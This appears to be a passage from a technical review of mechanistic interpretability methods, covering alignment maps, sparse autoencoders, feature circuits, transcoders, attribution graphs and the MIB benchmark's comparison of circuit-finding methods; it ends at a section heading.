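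They also checked whether the points between days on the circle represent the time of day. In prompts such as "It was 9 am on Monday", changing the time moved the activation around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far as changing the time did. In prompts where the model had to predict an hour, moving the activation along the curve barely changed the prediction. Moving it off the curve, along the remaining part of the difference between activations for late and early times, shifted the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore seems to represent the days as seven separate states, and fitting a smooth curve through known values doesn't show that a network uses the values between them.

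Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, describe an encoding that linear subspaces can't separate. They trained small recurrent networks to memorise a sequence and repeat it. These networks read one token at a time and store everything in a single vector. The researchers first expected each token to have its own subspace, and networks with 128 or more hidden units did learn this. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 units, instead marked each token's position by the magnitude of its contribution to the vector.

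A decimal number works in a similar way. The number 3.14 stores the digits 3, 1 and 4 along one axis, each at a different scale. Suppose a researcher wants to replace its second digit with the second digit of 2.75, to get 3.74. Copying the whole number brings all three digits along, and no rotation can separate them because they share an axis. The researcher has to subtract the old digit at its own scale, 0.1, and add the new one, 0.7. Such codes are a problem for DAS, but this evidence comes from small networks trained on one simple task, not from language models.

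### Replacing the rotation with a non-linear map

To search for such variables, a researcher replaces the rotation R with an invertible function φ, called an *alignment map*. With M marking the coordinates to swap, as before, the intervention becomes

h_new = φ⁻¹[ (1 − M) ∘ φ(h) + M ∘ φ(h′) ]

In the decimal example, φ could turn (3.14, 0, 0) into (3, 1, 4). Replacing the second coordinate with that of (2, 7, 5) gives (3, 7, 4), and φ⁻¹ turns this into (3.74, 0, 0). The map has to be invertible because the rest of the network needs an activation in its original form.

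Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, used a reversible residual network, or RevNet, as the map. In its basic form, each layer splits the vector into halves a and b and computes

a′ = a + F(b), then b′ = b + G(a′)

F and G are small trained networks. They don't have to be invertible, because subtracting G(a′) from b′ recovers b, and then subtracting F(b) from a′ recovers a. Training works as in DAS. Adding layers or making F and G wider lets the map represent more complex functions.

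The gain was clear on the equality task described earlier, in which a small network decides whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for the two equalities dropped substantially in the third layer with a linear map, but was nearly perfect in every layer with a ten-layer RevNet. The third layer may store the equalities in a non-linear form that the linear map misses, or the RevNet may compute them itself.

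### Why an unrestricted map can match any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues prove that with unrestricted maps a perfect match says nothing about which algorithm the network follows. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as text strings are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- For every layer and every possible output, some activation in that layer leads to that output.
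- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm that also solves the task has an alignment map with which every swap gives the output the algorithm predicts. The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights satisfy the second with probability 1, if rounding is ignored. The third can fail in theory, but they cite evidence that language models can produce nearly all their outputs in practice.

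The proof uses the map as a lookup table. Because each input has its own activation, the map can give every input new coordinates, each of which is enough to identify that input. An ordinary run maps the activation to these coordinates and back, which leaves it unchanged. A swap produces a combination of coordinates that no single input has, and the map can be defined to send this combination to any activation. The table shows this for the addition problems used earlier, with one coordinate assigned to the carry.

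| Carry coordinate from | Other coordinates from | The inverse map returns |
|---|---|---|
| 17 + 25 | 17 + 25 | The original activation, which gives 42 |
| 30 + 47 | 30 + 47 | The original activation, which gives 77 |
| 30 + 47 | 17 + 25 | Any unused activation that gives 32 |
| 17 + 25 | 30 + 47 | Any unused activation that gives 87 |

The coordinates identify both inputs, so they determine what the algorithm would output. By the third assumption, enough activations produce that output for every combination to have its own, which keeps the map invertible. But the map could just as well return activations that give 37 and 82, the predictions if the swapped variable were the whole sum of the ones digits. Both hypotheses would then have a perfect IIA, even though these swaps distinguish them in DAS.

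Philosophers have faced a similar problem. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, recount the early proposal that a physical system implements a computation if some mapping makes the system's states follow the computation's steps. "Triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this condition was too weak. Causal abstraction also requires the match to hold under interventions, but the theorem shows that even this is too weak without limits on the mapping.

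### Matches in networks that cannot do the task

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can find one. In the clearest experiment, they trained a network to use a known algorithm for computing "(A and B) or (B and C)", where A, B and C each say whether two objects are equal. This algorithm computes "A and B" and "B and C" first, and the network was trained to store these intermediate variables in its second layer. An equivalent algorithm computes "A or C" first and then combines the result with B. Linear maps reached a perfect IIA for the algorithm the network used and about 0.75 for the other, so their scores identified the right one. RevNets scored almost perfectly for both. The same pattern appeared in a network trained to use the second algorithm, where linear maps scored about 0.65 for the first.

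They then studied indirect object identification in Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The hypothesised variable was whether the giver is the first or second person named. Using RevNets, they found a match even in the two smallest models, which never learn the task. The IIA was 100% in untrained models of every size.

The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it does not cover the untrained models. On an ordinary run, the map still changes nothing, and an untrained model gets the answer wrong. After a swap, however, the map can produce an activation from which even random layers output the predicted name. The trained map must therefore be doing the task in these experiments, rather than the model.

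Training doesn't always find a map, even when the theorem guarantees that one exists. When the hypothesised variable in the equality task was the first object itself, the IIA stayed near 50% for every type of map. With 1.28 million training examples, it never exceeded 55% even on the training data, whereas with 1,000 it exceeded 99% on those examples. The RevNet could memorise a small lookup table but apparently lacked the capacity for a large one. A low IIA with a flexible map is therefore also hard to interpret.

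### Stricter tests of a match

One response is to allow only simple maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer RevNet had almost perfect IIA throughout training, whereas a linear map's IIA rose roughly as the model learned the task. This makes the linear result seem more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't justify this intuition formally. Allowing only linear maps also assumes that the network stores its variables linearly.

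Linear maps can also produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a map can connect a direction that separates the prompts to an unrelated direction that controls the output. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and the second makes the next verb singular when negative and plural when positive. Both nouns are singular, so their activations are (−1, −1) and (1, −1).

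A rotation reads and changes the activation along the same direction. Whichever direction the researcher chooses, copying from "woman" into "man" can raise the second coordinate by at most 1, from −1 to 0, which isn't enough to make the verb plural. A general linear map can read along one direction and change the activation along another. It can read the gender coordinate, which differs by 2 between the two words, and add that difference to both coordinates, which gives (1, 1) and makes the verb plural. Gender then appears to control the number of the verb, although the network never connects the two. A rotation could also make the verb plural if the gap between the genders were wider.

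Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such matches in practice with a rotation followed by a linear map of two coordinates. In Pythia-1B, the gender of the subject came to control whether the verb was singular or plural. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found a subspace that appeared to hold the carry in two-digit addition, a variable that rotations alone had failed to find.

Several checks suggest that the model doesn't use this subspace for addition. Prompts with and without a carry differed along one diagonal of the subspace, but the answer changed along the other. In subject-verb agreement, by contrast, where the model does appear to use the subspace found, the prompts already lay in the regions that give their own answers. Removing the carry subspace lowered addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, although other components may have compensated. The same carry information could also be made to change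 the answer by amounts other than 10, which the carrying algorithm doesn't do.

Testing on new inputs is a stronger check against lookup tables, but it can still miss them if the new inputs reuse material from the training data. The RevNets reached 100% in untrained Pythia models on sentences outside the training data, but those sentences reused names from it. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested with new names, they found no match in the untrained 410-million-parameter model. In the trained one, the RevNet still scored perfectly and the linear map fairly high. This fits the view of Geiger, Harding and Icard that generalisation and prediction are the best ways to examine claims about implementation. The result covers only one task and one model, though, and the false matches for gender and the carry also worked on held-out prompts.

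The experiment with new names also shows why a comparison with an untrained network is useful. Both networks score perfectly with shared names, but only the trained network does with new ones, so a researcher can learn little about training from the shared-name result. This comparison probably can't expose the false match between gender and verb number, though. An untrained network is unlikely to have a direction that reliably controls the verb, so the match would appear only after training and look genuine.

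A complexity penalty would favour the simplest map that works. The Pythia results give this idea some support, because RevNets with one or two layers matched the trained 410-million-parameter model perfectly, while a match earlier in training needed more layers. Sutter, Minder and colleagues did not test a penalty, and they point out that research on probes has not settled the same trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Probe researchers have tried measuring how much a probe can memorise, plotting accuracy against complexity, and choosing the probe with the shortest description. A penalty would also do little against the false matches in *Parasite Features*, since the maps that produce them add only a two-by-two matrix to an ordinary rotation.

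## Building a dictionary of features first and then searching it

Trained rotations and non-linear maps can only find variables that the researcher has already thought of. Dictionary methods remove this restriction by splitting the search into two stages. In the first, the researcher trains a small network on activations from ordinary text, without labels or a task, to get a long but finite list of candidate directions. In the second, they measure how much each candidate affects the output on a particular task. Mueller and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders, the usual tool for the first stage, are correlational. They can reveal what an activation encodes without needing a prior hypothesis, but the network may not use that information. The second stage tests whether the network uses it, but only for candidates on the list.

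### Learning the dictionary

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation vector from a few entries of a large dictionary. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained them on Pythia-70M, a small open model, at every attention block, MLP and residual stream layer. For an activation x, the autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(W_E(x − b_D) + b_E)

x̂ = W_D f + b_D

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The first line is the encoder, which gives the activation fᵢ of every dictionary feature. The second is the decoder, which adds up the features' directions, weighted by their activations. Each direction vᵢ is a column of W_D with length one. Training adjusts the two matrices and the biases b_E and b_D to minimise

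‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

averaged over many activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active features, so the autoencoder uses only a few at a time. Marks and colleagues gave each dictionary 64 times as many features as the activation has coordinates.

In the earlier example of superposition, with three concepts in two neurons, a weighted sum and a cut-off at zero recovered a concept that was present alone. An encoder that has learned the three directions, with all biases at zero, does the same calculation, and the decoder then returns the original vector exactly. When A and B are both present with strength 1, the vector is (0.5, 0.87), but the encoder gives A and B a strength of only 0.5 each. The decoder therefore returns (0.25, 0.43), half the original vector, and the other half is reconstruction error.

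The penalty also introduces error, because it shrinks strong features and drops weak ones, whether or not later layers depend on them. If a concept contributes a vector of length a in a direction that overlaps with no other, the loss at activation f is (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a concept of strength 2 gets an activation of 1.8, and one of strength 0.1 gets zero. Many newer dictionaries replace ReLU with JumpReLU, which leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise outputs zero. The public dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, which Marks and colleagues also used, use JumpReLU.

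### Scoring features, errors and edges

With 16,384 features at each of 26 layers, patching every feature once takes 425,984 forward passes per prompt. The researcher can skip features that are inactive on both prompts, because patching them has no effect. But if 50 features are active at each layer and position, a 15-token prompt still leaves 19,500 to test. Marks and colleagues therefore estimate the effects with attribution patching.

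The slope for each feature is the part of ∇ₓm, the gradient at the activation x, that lies along the feature's direction, so the estimated effect is

score(i) = (fᵢ′ − fᵢ) × (∇ₓm · vᵢ)

where fᵢ′ is the feature's activation on the counterfactual prompt. Suppose a dictionary contains the direction (0.6, 0.8), which stored grammatical number in an earlier example, and its activation falls from 7 to 2. If the gradient is (0.05, 0.1), the slope is 0.11 and the score is −0.55.

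The part of the activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild also affects the output. Marks and colleagues treat this error, x − x̂, as another node alongside the features. The features and the error add up exactly to the original activation, so including them in the computation doesn't change the output. With this formula, their scores also add up to the score of the whole vector. A high score for the error therefore indicates that the dictionary has missed something important at that place, but doesn't show what.

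The plain gradient gave accurate estimates except in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where they were too low. Marks and colleagues therefore used integrated gradients with ten points. They kept every node whose average score exceeded a threshold and then scored the edges between nodes:

score(u → d) = ∇_d m · ∇_u d · (u′ − u)

The method scores an edge by multiplying the change in the upstream node u by the downstream node d's response to u and by the output's response to d. Part of the residual stream's influence on the next layer passes through the attention and MLP nodes in between, so the method subtracts that part to avoid counting it twice. For example, if the total response is 0.8, and an MLP feature responds by 0.6 and passes on half of that, the direct edge gets 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

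### Features and neurons on subject-verb agreement

Marks and colleagues tested these circuits on four kinds of subject-verb agreement, such as choosing the verb after "The secretaries near the cars". They set every node outside a circuit to its average value and evaluated the circuit on new sentences. They left the first third of each circuit out of the evaluation because early features tend to respond to specific words, and the new sentences used different words.

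In circuits built from dictionary features, about 100 nodes explained most of Pythia-70M's performance, and about 500 explained most of Gemma-2-2B's. Circuits built from neurons needed about 1,500 and 50,000 nodes, respectively, to explain half. The advantage of features over neurons is real but smaller than these counts suggest, because a feature circuit can also include error nodes, each of which is a whole vector, while a neuron is a single number. An earlier version of the paper reports that the errors in Pythia-70M made up 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely damaged performance, while removing those of the attention blocks and MLPs did less harm.

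To understand how the models did the task, Marks and colleagues had to use much smaller circuits. For agreement across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like", they examined 86 nodes in Pythia-70M and 223 in Gemma-2-2B. In both models, some features detect the number of the subject and directly promote matching verb forms. The models also use features that detect the clause's boundaries to carry the subject's number to the end of the clause. But each of these circuits had a faithfulness of only 0.21, which means it accounts for about a fifth of the model's performance.

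### Removing an unwanted cue from a classifier

Marks and colleagues also used a feature circuit to change what a classifier relies on. They trained it on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by using gender alone. The procedure, called SHIFT, works as follows:

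1. Find the features that contribute most to the classifier's accuracy on the training data.
2. Look at the texts that activate each feature and the words it promotes, and judge whether it is relevant to profession.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same data.

The circuit had 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 to be irrelevant. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table gives the results from the earlier version of the paper by Marks and colleagues. A gender score near 50% means that the predictions no longer depend on gender.

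| Classifier | Agreement with profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT with retraining nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data, although SHIFT used no examples that separated gender from profession. Choosing neurons instead was much less effective, even when the researchers used the balanced data to guide the choice. Marks and colleagues could not run SHIFT on neurons because they could interpret almost none of them.

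However, the task may be too easy to show that a dictionary is necessary. An Alignment Forum post, *SHIFT relies on token level features to de bias Bias in Bios*, reports that removing only the 10 features at the embedding layer, before the model has combined any words, gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% for the worst group. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the training texts worked better and required no dictionary. A classifier trained on the remaining words, using an earlier layer, reached 93.7% overall and 89.2% for the worst group. The post recommends further tests of SHIFT on concepts that no list of words can remove, such as whether a reward model favours correct answers or flattering ones.

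### Replacing the MLPs with transcoders

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that feature circuits are difficult to trace through an MLP because a sparse autoencoder's feature usually combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. A *transcoder* avoids this problem by using a sparse set of features to predict the MLP's output from its input. Researchers can then follow connections between features without going through the neurons.

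Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. If xˡ is the residual stream at layer l and yˡ the MLP's output there, the transcoder computes

aˡ = JumpReLU(W_encˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = Σ over k ≤ l of W_dec^(k→l) aᵏ

Here W_dec^(k→l) maps the features at layer k to the MLP output at layer l. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ and y, summed over layers, plus a penalty for each feature i:

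λ tanh(c × ‖W_dec,i‖ × aᵢ)

The constant c sets how quickly the penalty rises, and ‖W_dec,i‖ measures the size of the feature's combined output. Because tanh levels off at 1, making an already strong feature stronger barely raises this penalty, whereas it would raise the simple penalty above.

Substituting the transcoder for all the MLPs gives a *replacement model*. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features. Its replacement model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, all of which the original had completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. On the other half, the substitution changed the chosen token before any analysis of the mechanism began.

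To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore correct the replacement model by adding the reconstruction error at every layer and position, and by fixing the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values from the original run. The corrected model gives exactly the original output on that prompt only because these corrections supply the difference, so the match is not evidence that the two models use the same mechanism.

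### From features to an attribution graph

Once the attention weights and divisors are fixed, each feature's input depends linearly on the activations of earlier features. Ameisen and colleagues use this to draw an *attribution graph*, whose nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the errors and the possible next tokens. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

A(s → t) = aₛ × w(s → t)

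where aₛ is the activation of s, and w(s → t) adds up all the direct routes between the two features through the residual stream and attention. The weights of the edges into a feature add up to its total input before the JumpReLU. If a feature receives 3 from one source, 1 from another and −0.5 from an error node, for example, its input is 3.5. One backward pass per target computes all of its incoming edges. Unlike the gradient estimates for the original network, this breakdown is exact, but it is exact only for the corrected replacement model.

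Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers remove the less influential ones. They take the absolute value of every edge weight and rescale the inputs to each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on every other along routes of any length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Suppose the output gets 60% of its input from feature P and 40% from feature Q, and feature R supplies half of P's input and a quarter of Q's. R's influence on the output is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4. Because the calculation uses absolute values, two strong inputs that cancel each other still count as influential.

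The default setting keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. On one prompt that asks for an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes accounted for 87% of the input to the important nodes, and a smaller graph with 55 nodes accounted for 70%.

Many of the remaining features have nearly the same role. In a prompt that includes "Digital", three features respond to that word in different contexts, but only the word's first letter matters for the acronym. The researchers combine such features by hand into groups called *supernodes*. They also tried clustering features automatically by their output vectors or their connections in the graph. No automatic method produced all the groupings they needed, so the structure of the final diagram depends partly on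 human judgement.

Researchers can also use clustering to choose which behaviours to study. Marks and colleagues grouped passages of text by the activations and gradients they produce in Pythia-70M, then found a feature circuit for each of thousands of groups. In one group, the next word was usually "to". The circuit showed that the model predicted it in two ways, one using words that can take an infinitive and the other using the objects of verbs and prepositions. Similar passages can therefore depend on different mechanisms. Marks and colleagues leave open how to evaluate such groups.

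### Checking the graph in the original model

A search without a hypothesis can find a mechanism that a researcher testing only one algorithm could miss. The earlier examples of distributed alignment search started from the hypothesis that a model might carry the one. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the attribution graph instead suggests parallel routes. On one route, a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activates features for sums ending in 5. On others, features estimate the size of the sum. Together, the last digit and the estimated size indicate 95.

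Ameisen and colleagues check such a graph by changing the features in the original model. They usually set a group of features to the negative of its normal activation and see whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. When they did this to the features for the 6 in 36, the features for the last digit of the sum weakened, while those for its size stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. But the same change to the features for the 9 in 59 gave 91, not the 92 expected from keeping the tens digit and adding 6 to 6, and they warn against drawing strong conclusions from the exact numbers.

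These tests are fairly coarse. The researchers often change several features at once, mainly check the direction of the effects, and choose the range of layers that gives the largest effect, which makes agreement more likely. They also hold the attention weights fixed during the intervention, so the test can't reveal effects that work by changing where the model attends.

Broader checks gave mixed results. Across pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature in the original model. When the researchers made the same changes in the corrected replacement model and the original, the resulting changes in activations one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, and larger dictionaries made the errors in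 magnitude worse. The graphs are therefore more reliable for forming hypotheses about nearby features than for predicting effects many layers later.

Across the prompts that Anthropic's researchers tried, the graphs gave them satisfying insight in about a quarter of cases, and the examples they published come from the successes. Ameisen and colleagues describe several ways in which a graph can fail:

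- In "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that "Sally" comes from the earlier "Sally". It doesn't explain why the model attends to that word, which is the main part of the mechanism.
- On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt, but not to how the model recognised 1945 as correct.
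- On a disguised request for malicious software, almost all the nodes at the disguised words were errors, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.
- The graph includes only active features. If a model answers because something has suppressed its "can't answer" features, the graph omits them unless the researcher already suspects their role and adds them.

The first two failures follow from fixing the attention weights. *Interpretability in the Wild* did trace how some heads in GPT-2 small influence where others attend. For behaviours that depend on attention, a graph of transcoder features can therefore be less informative than an older search over heads.

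### What the dictionary leaves out

No scoring method can recover a concept that the dictionary lacks. Dictionaries are trained to reconstruct activations, not to keep what matters for a task. Leaving out a concept that occurs rarely, or that changes the activation only slightly, adds little to the average error, even if that concept determines the answer on some prompts. Its effect then appears in an error node or mixed into the scores of other features. So even when some features score highly, a more important one may be missing from the dictionary.

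Larger dictionaries reduce the error but don't remove it. With 10 million features, the transcoder for the 18-layer model had a normalised error of about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token on average. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, 30 million features left an error of 21.7%, with 235 active. Training also takes a lot of computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a transcoder with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model would take about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI processor, and one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours. The transcoder only has to be trained once per model, and researchers can then use it to study any number of prompts.

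Dictionary size also changes what counts as a feature. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". No feature was active on all twelve, so the dictionary had no general feature for producing that word. Features became more specific as the dictionary grew, which is called *feature splitting*. A related problem is *feature absorption*, where a general feature is inactive in some cases because a more specific feature covers them. For example, a feature for American cities might not activate on New York or Los Angeles. When a concept is divided among several features, a search may give each one a low score even if the concept has a large effect. A smaller dictionary may reduce the splitting, but it captures less of the computation.

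The result can also depend on chance, because training starts from random values and two runs may find different features. If a dictionary has room for only two of three equally common and equally strong concepts, leaving out any one of them gives the same loss. Ameisen and colleagues list the lack of a canonical dictionary as a known problem with sparse autoencoders. Repeating a search with a second dictionary is therefore a useful check, because a result that appears with only one may reflect how that dictionary divided up the activations.

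Some improvements address these problems. "Matryoshka" autoencoders aim to keep general and specific features in the same dictionary, and other designs add skip connections or train the dictionary to preserve later activations. The cross-layer transcoder also improves on training a separate transcoder for each layer. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, 61% of the influence on the output came from the prompt's tokens rather than from errors when they used a cross-layer transcoder, compared with 37% for separate transcoders. In another, the cross-layer transcoder shortened the average path between token and output from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

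However, the shorter paths can hide part of the mechanism. For a prompt about which country Copenhagen is in, the separate transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder combined the repeated Copenhagen features into features in the first layer, so this interaction disappeared from the graph. If the interaction does occur in the original model, the simpler graph is less accurate.

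Other researchers can now test the method on open models. Anthropic's *Open source circuit tracing* announced a library for finding such circuits. A report on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, presents replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations.

Another response is to skip the learned dictionary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that circuits can be small even when their nodes are ordinary neurons. Using neurons directly adds no reconstruction error and requires no extra training, so if this holds widely, the case for dictionaries depends more on how understandable their features are than on how few a circuit needs.

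### Decomposing the weights instead

Dictionaries divide up activations, but the mechanisms that produce those activations are in the weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues for studying the weights directly because features can split and the geometry of a learned dictionary often remains unexplained. *Parameter decomposition* therefore looks for weight components that add up to the original network. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 3) is the sum of one with rows (2, 0) and (0, 0) and another with rows (0, 0) and (0, 3). On the input (1, 0), the first component alone gives the same output as the full matrix, (2, 0).

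*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) sets out three aims for such components. They should sum to the original weights, each input should need as few of them as possible, and each component should be simple, spanning few matrices and few ranks. (The rank is the number of independent directions that a matrix can write to.)

The attribution-based method from *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) uses gradients to estimate how important each component is for a given input. It then runs the network with only the most important components and trains them to reproduce the original output. These components can span several layers, whereas ordinary matrix factorisation, such as singular value decomposition, handles only one layer at a time and can't separate mechanisms in superposition.

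The stochastic method uses smaller, rank-one components and learns how important each is for a given input, so the researcher doesn't have to fix how many are active. A third approach, local loss landscape decomposition, also learns directions in the space of weights, but trains them to reconstruct gradients for individual inputs instead of the weights. Ameisen and colleagues say attribution-based decomposition has had initial success, but only in small-scale settings, so these methods can't yet replace dictionaries for searching a large language model.

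## How the search methods compare on shared tests

Researchers usually test a search method on their own choice of models, tasks, counterfactual prompts and output measures, so scores from different studies are rarely comparable. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues published in 2025, keeps these the same for every method. In its original tests, gradient estimates worked best for finding circuits, and trained rotations worked best for finding variables. However, some of the gaps between methods come from how the benchmark scores them.

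### The tasks and models

MIB has four tasks:

- indirect object identification (IOI)
- addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits
- multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, where the prompt itself states the colour
- ARC, a set of school science questions with an easy part and a harder one

The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with 2 billion and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. MIB pairs a model with a task only if the model gets at least 75% of the answers right.

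*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers tune their methods on public data, then upload their results for scoring on a private test set. For IOI, the private set has names and objects that don't occur in the public training or test data.

The amount of data varies widely. IOI has 10,000 training prompts and 1,000 in each test set, whereas the colour questions have 110 and 50. An accuracy of 90% on 50 prompts has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so small differences on the colour questions could be due to chance.

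### Two scores for a circuit

A search that scores every edge can produce a circuit of any size. MIB therefore builds nine circuits from each list of scores, containing from 0.1% to 50% of the network, and measures the faithfulness f of each one. As before, f is 1 for a circuit that matches the full network and 0 for one that does no better than full ablation. If Cₖ is the circuit that contains a share k of the network, the two scores are

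circuit performance ratio (CPR) = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

circuit-model distance (CMD) = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

CPR is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. Three invented curves show the difference:

| Faithfulness | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at every size | 1 | 0 |
| 2 at every size | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 in the lower half of the range, 1.5 in the upper half | 1 | 0.5 |

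CPR gives higher scores to circuits that do the task better than the network does, so it is useful for finding the components that help. CMD is more suitable for describing what the network does, including the parts that lower its performance.

The two scores also use different circuits. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) explain in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* that MIB ranks edges by their signed scores for CPR, which puts harmful edges last, but by absolute value for CMD. A method can therefore do well on one score and badly on the other. On IOI in Qwen-2.5, for example, plain edge attribution patching (EAP) had a CPR of only 0.26 but a fairly good CMD of 0.15.

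Both areas use a linear scale for size, which gives small circuits little weight. If a method's circuits failed completely at sizes up to 5% of the network and were perfect from 10% onwards, its CMD would be only about 0.075, close to the average for the best methods. Hanna and colleagues were looking for circuits with 1% to 2% of the edges, and a method's success at that size hardly affects either score.

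To compare different mediators, MIB counts a component as all of its outgoing edges, and one coordinate of a 768-number output as 1/768 of those edges. This puts a search over whole components at a disadvantage. If only one of a head's edges matters, an edge search can include just that edge, but a component search has to count all of them toward its allowance.

MIB also includes a small model from InterpBench, a collection of networks trained to contain circuits specified in advance. A method scores higher on this model when it ranks the edges of the known circuit above the others. The score doesn't depend on how well a circuit works after ablation.

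### Gradient estimates against exact patching

The table compares several ways of scoring edges. EAP-IG appears in two versions, one that blends the two prompts' token vectors ("inputs") and one that blends activations inside the network ("activations"). The first two results columns show the CMD.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
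| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| EAP, optimal ablation | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.77 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average, but the size of its lead depends on the score. Over the eleven combinations of model and task, its mean CPR was 1.56, compared with 0.93 for plain EAP. Its lead on mean CMD was small, at about 0.068 compared with 0.075, and plain EAP would be slightly ahead without IOI in Qwen-2.5. This is one of the fairer comparisons in the benchmark, because both methods use the same prompts, replacement values and circuit sizes.

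The results for exact patching are odd, since the gradient methods are meant to approximate it. On the same task, its CMD was the lowest in the table for GPT-2 small but 0.49 for Qwen-2.5. On the known circuit, it did worse than random scores. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues offer two explanations. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it takes so many runs, and it tests each edge separately, so it misses effects that edges have only in combination.

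Having fewer examples can't be the whole explanation, because the added noise should push a ranking towards the random score but not below it. Testing edges separately explains more of the results on Qwen-2.5, where EAP-IG with blended inputs, which changes all the edges together, had a far lower CMD. Isolating Path Effects, another method that makes exact replacements, one path at a time, showed the same pattern, with a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 small and 0.57 on Qwen-2.5, according to Arad and colleagues.

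But plain EAP also estimates each edge's effect separately, and it scored 0.73 on the known circuit, so separate testing doesn't explain why exact patching did so badly there. Running both methods on the same number of examples would at least show how much the difference in data matters.

Exact patching also looks much better when judged by CPR. It scored 2.30 on GPT-2 small, compared with 1.20 for plain EAP, and 1.21 on Qwen-2.5, compared with 0.26. These results don't show that gradient estimates generally find better circuits than exact measurements.

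### Effects of the replacement value and the type of mediator

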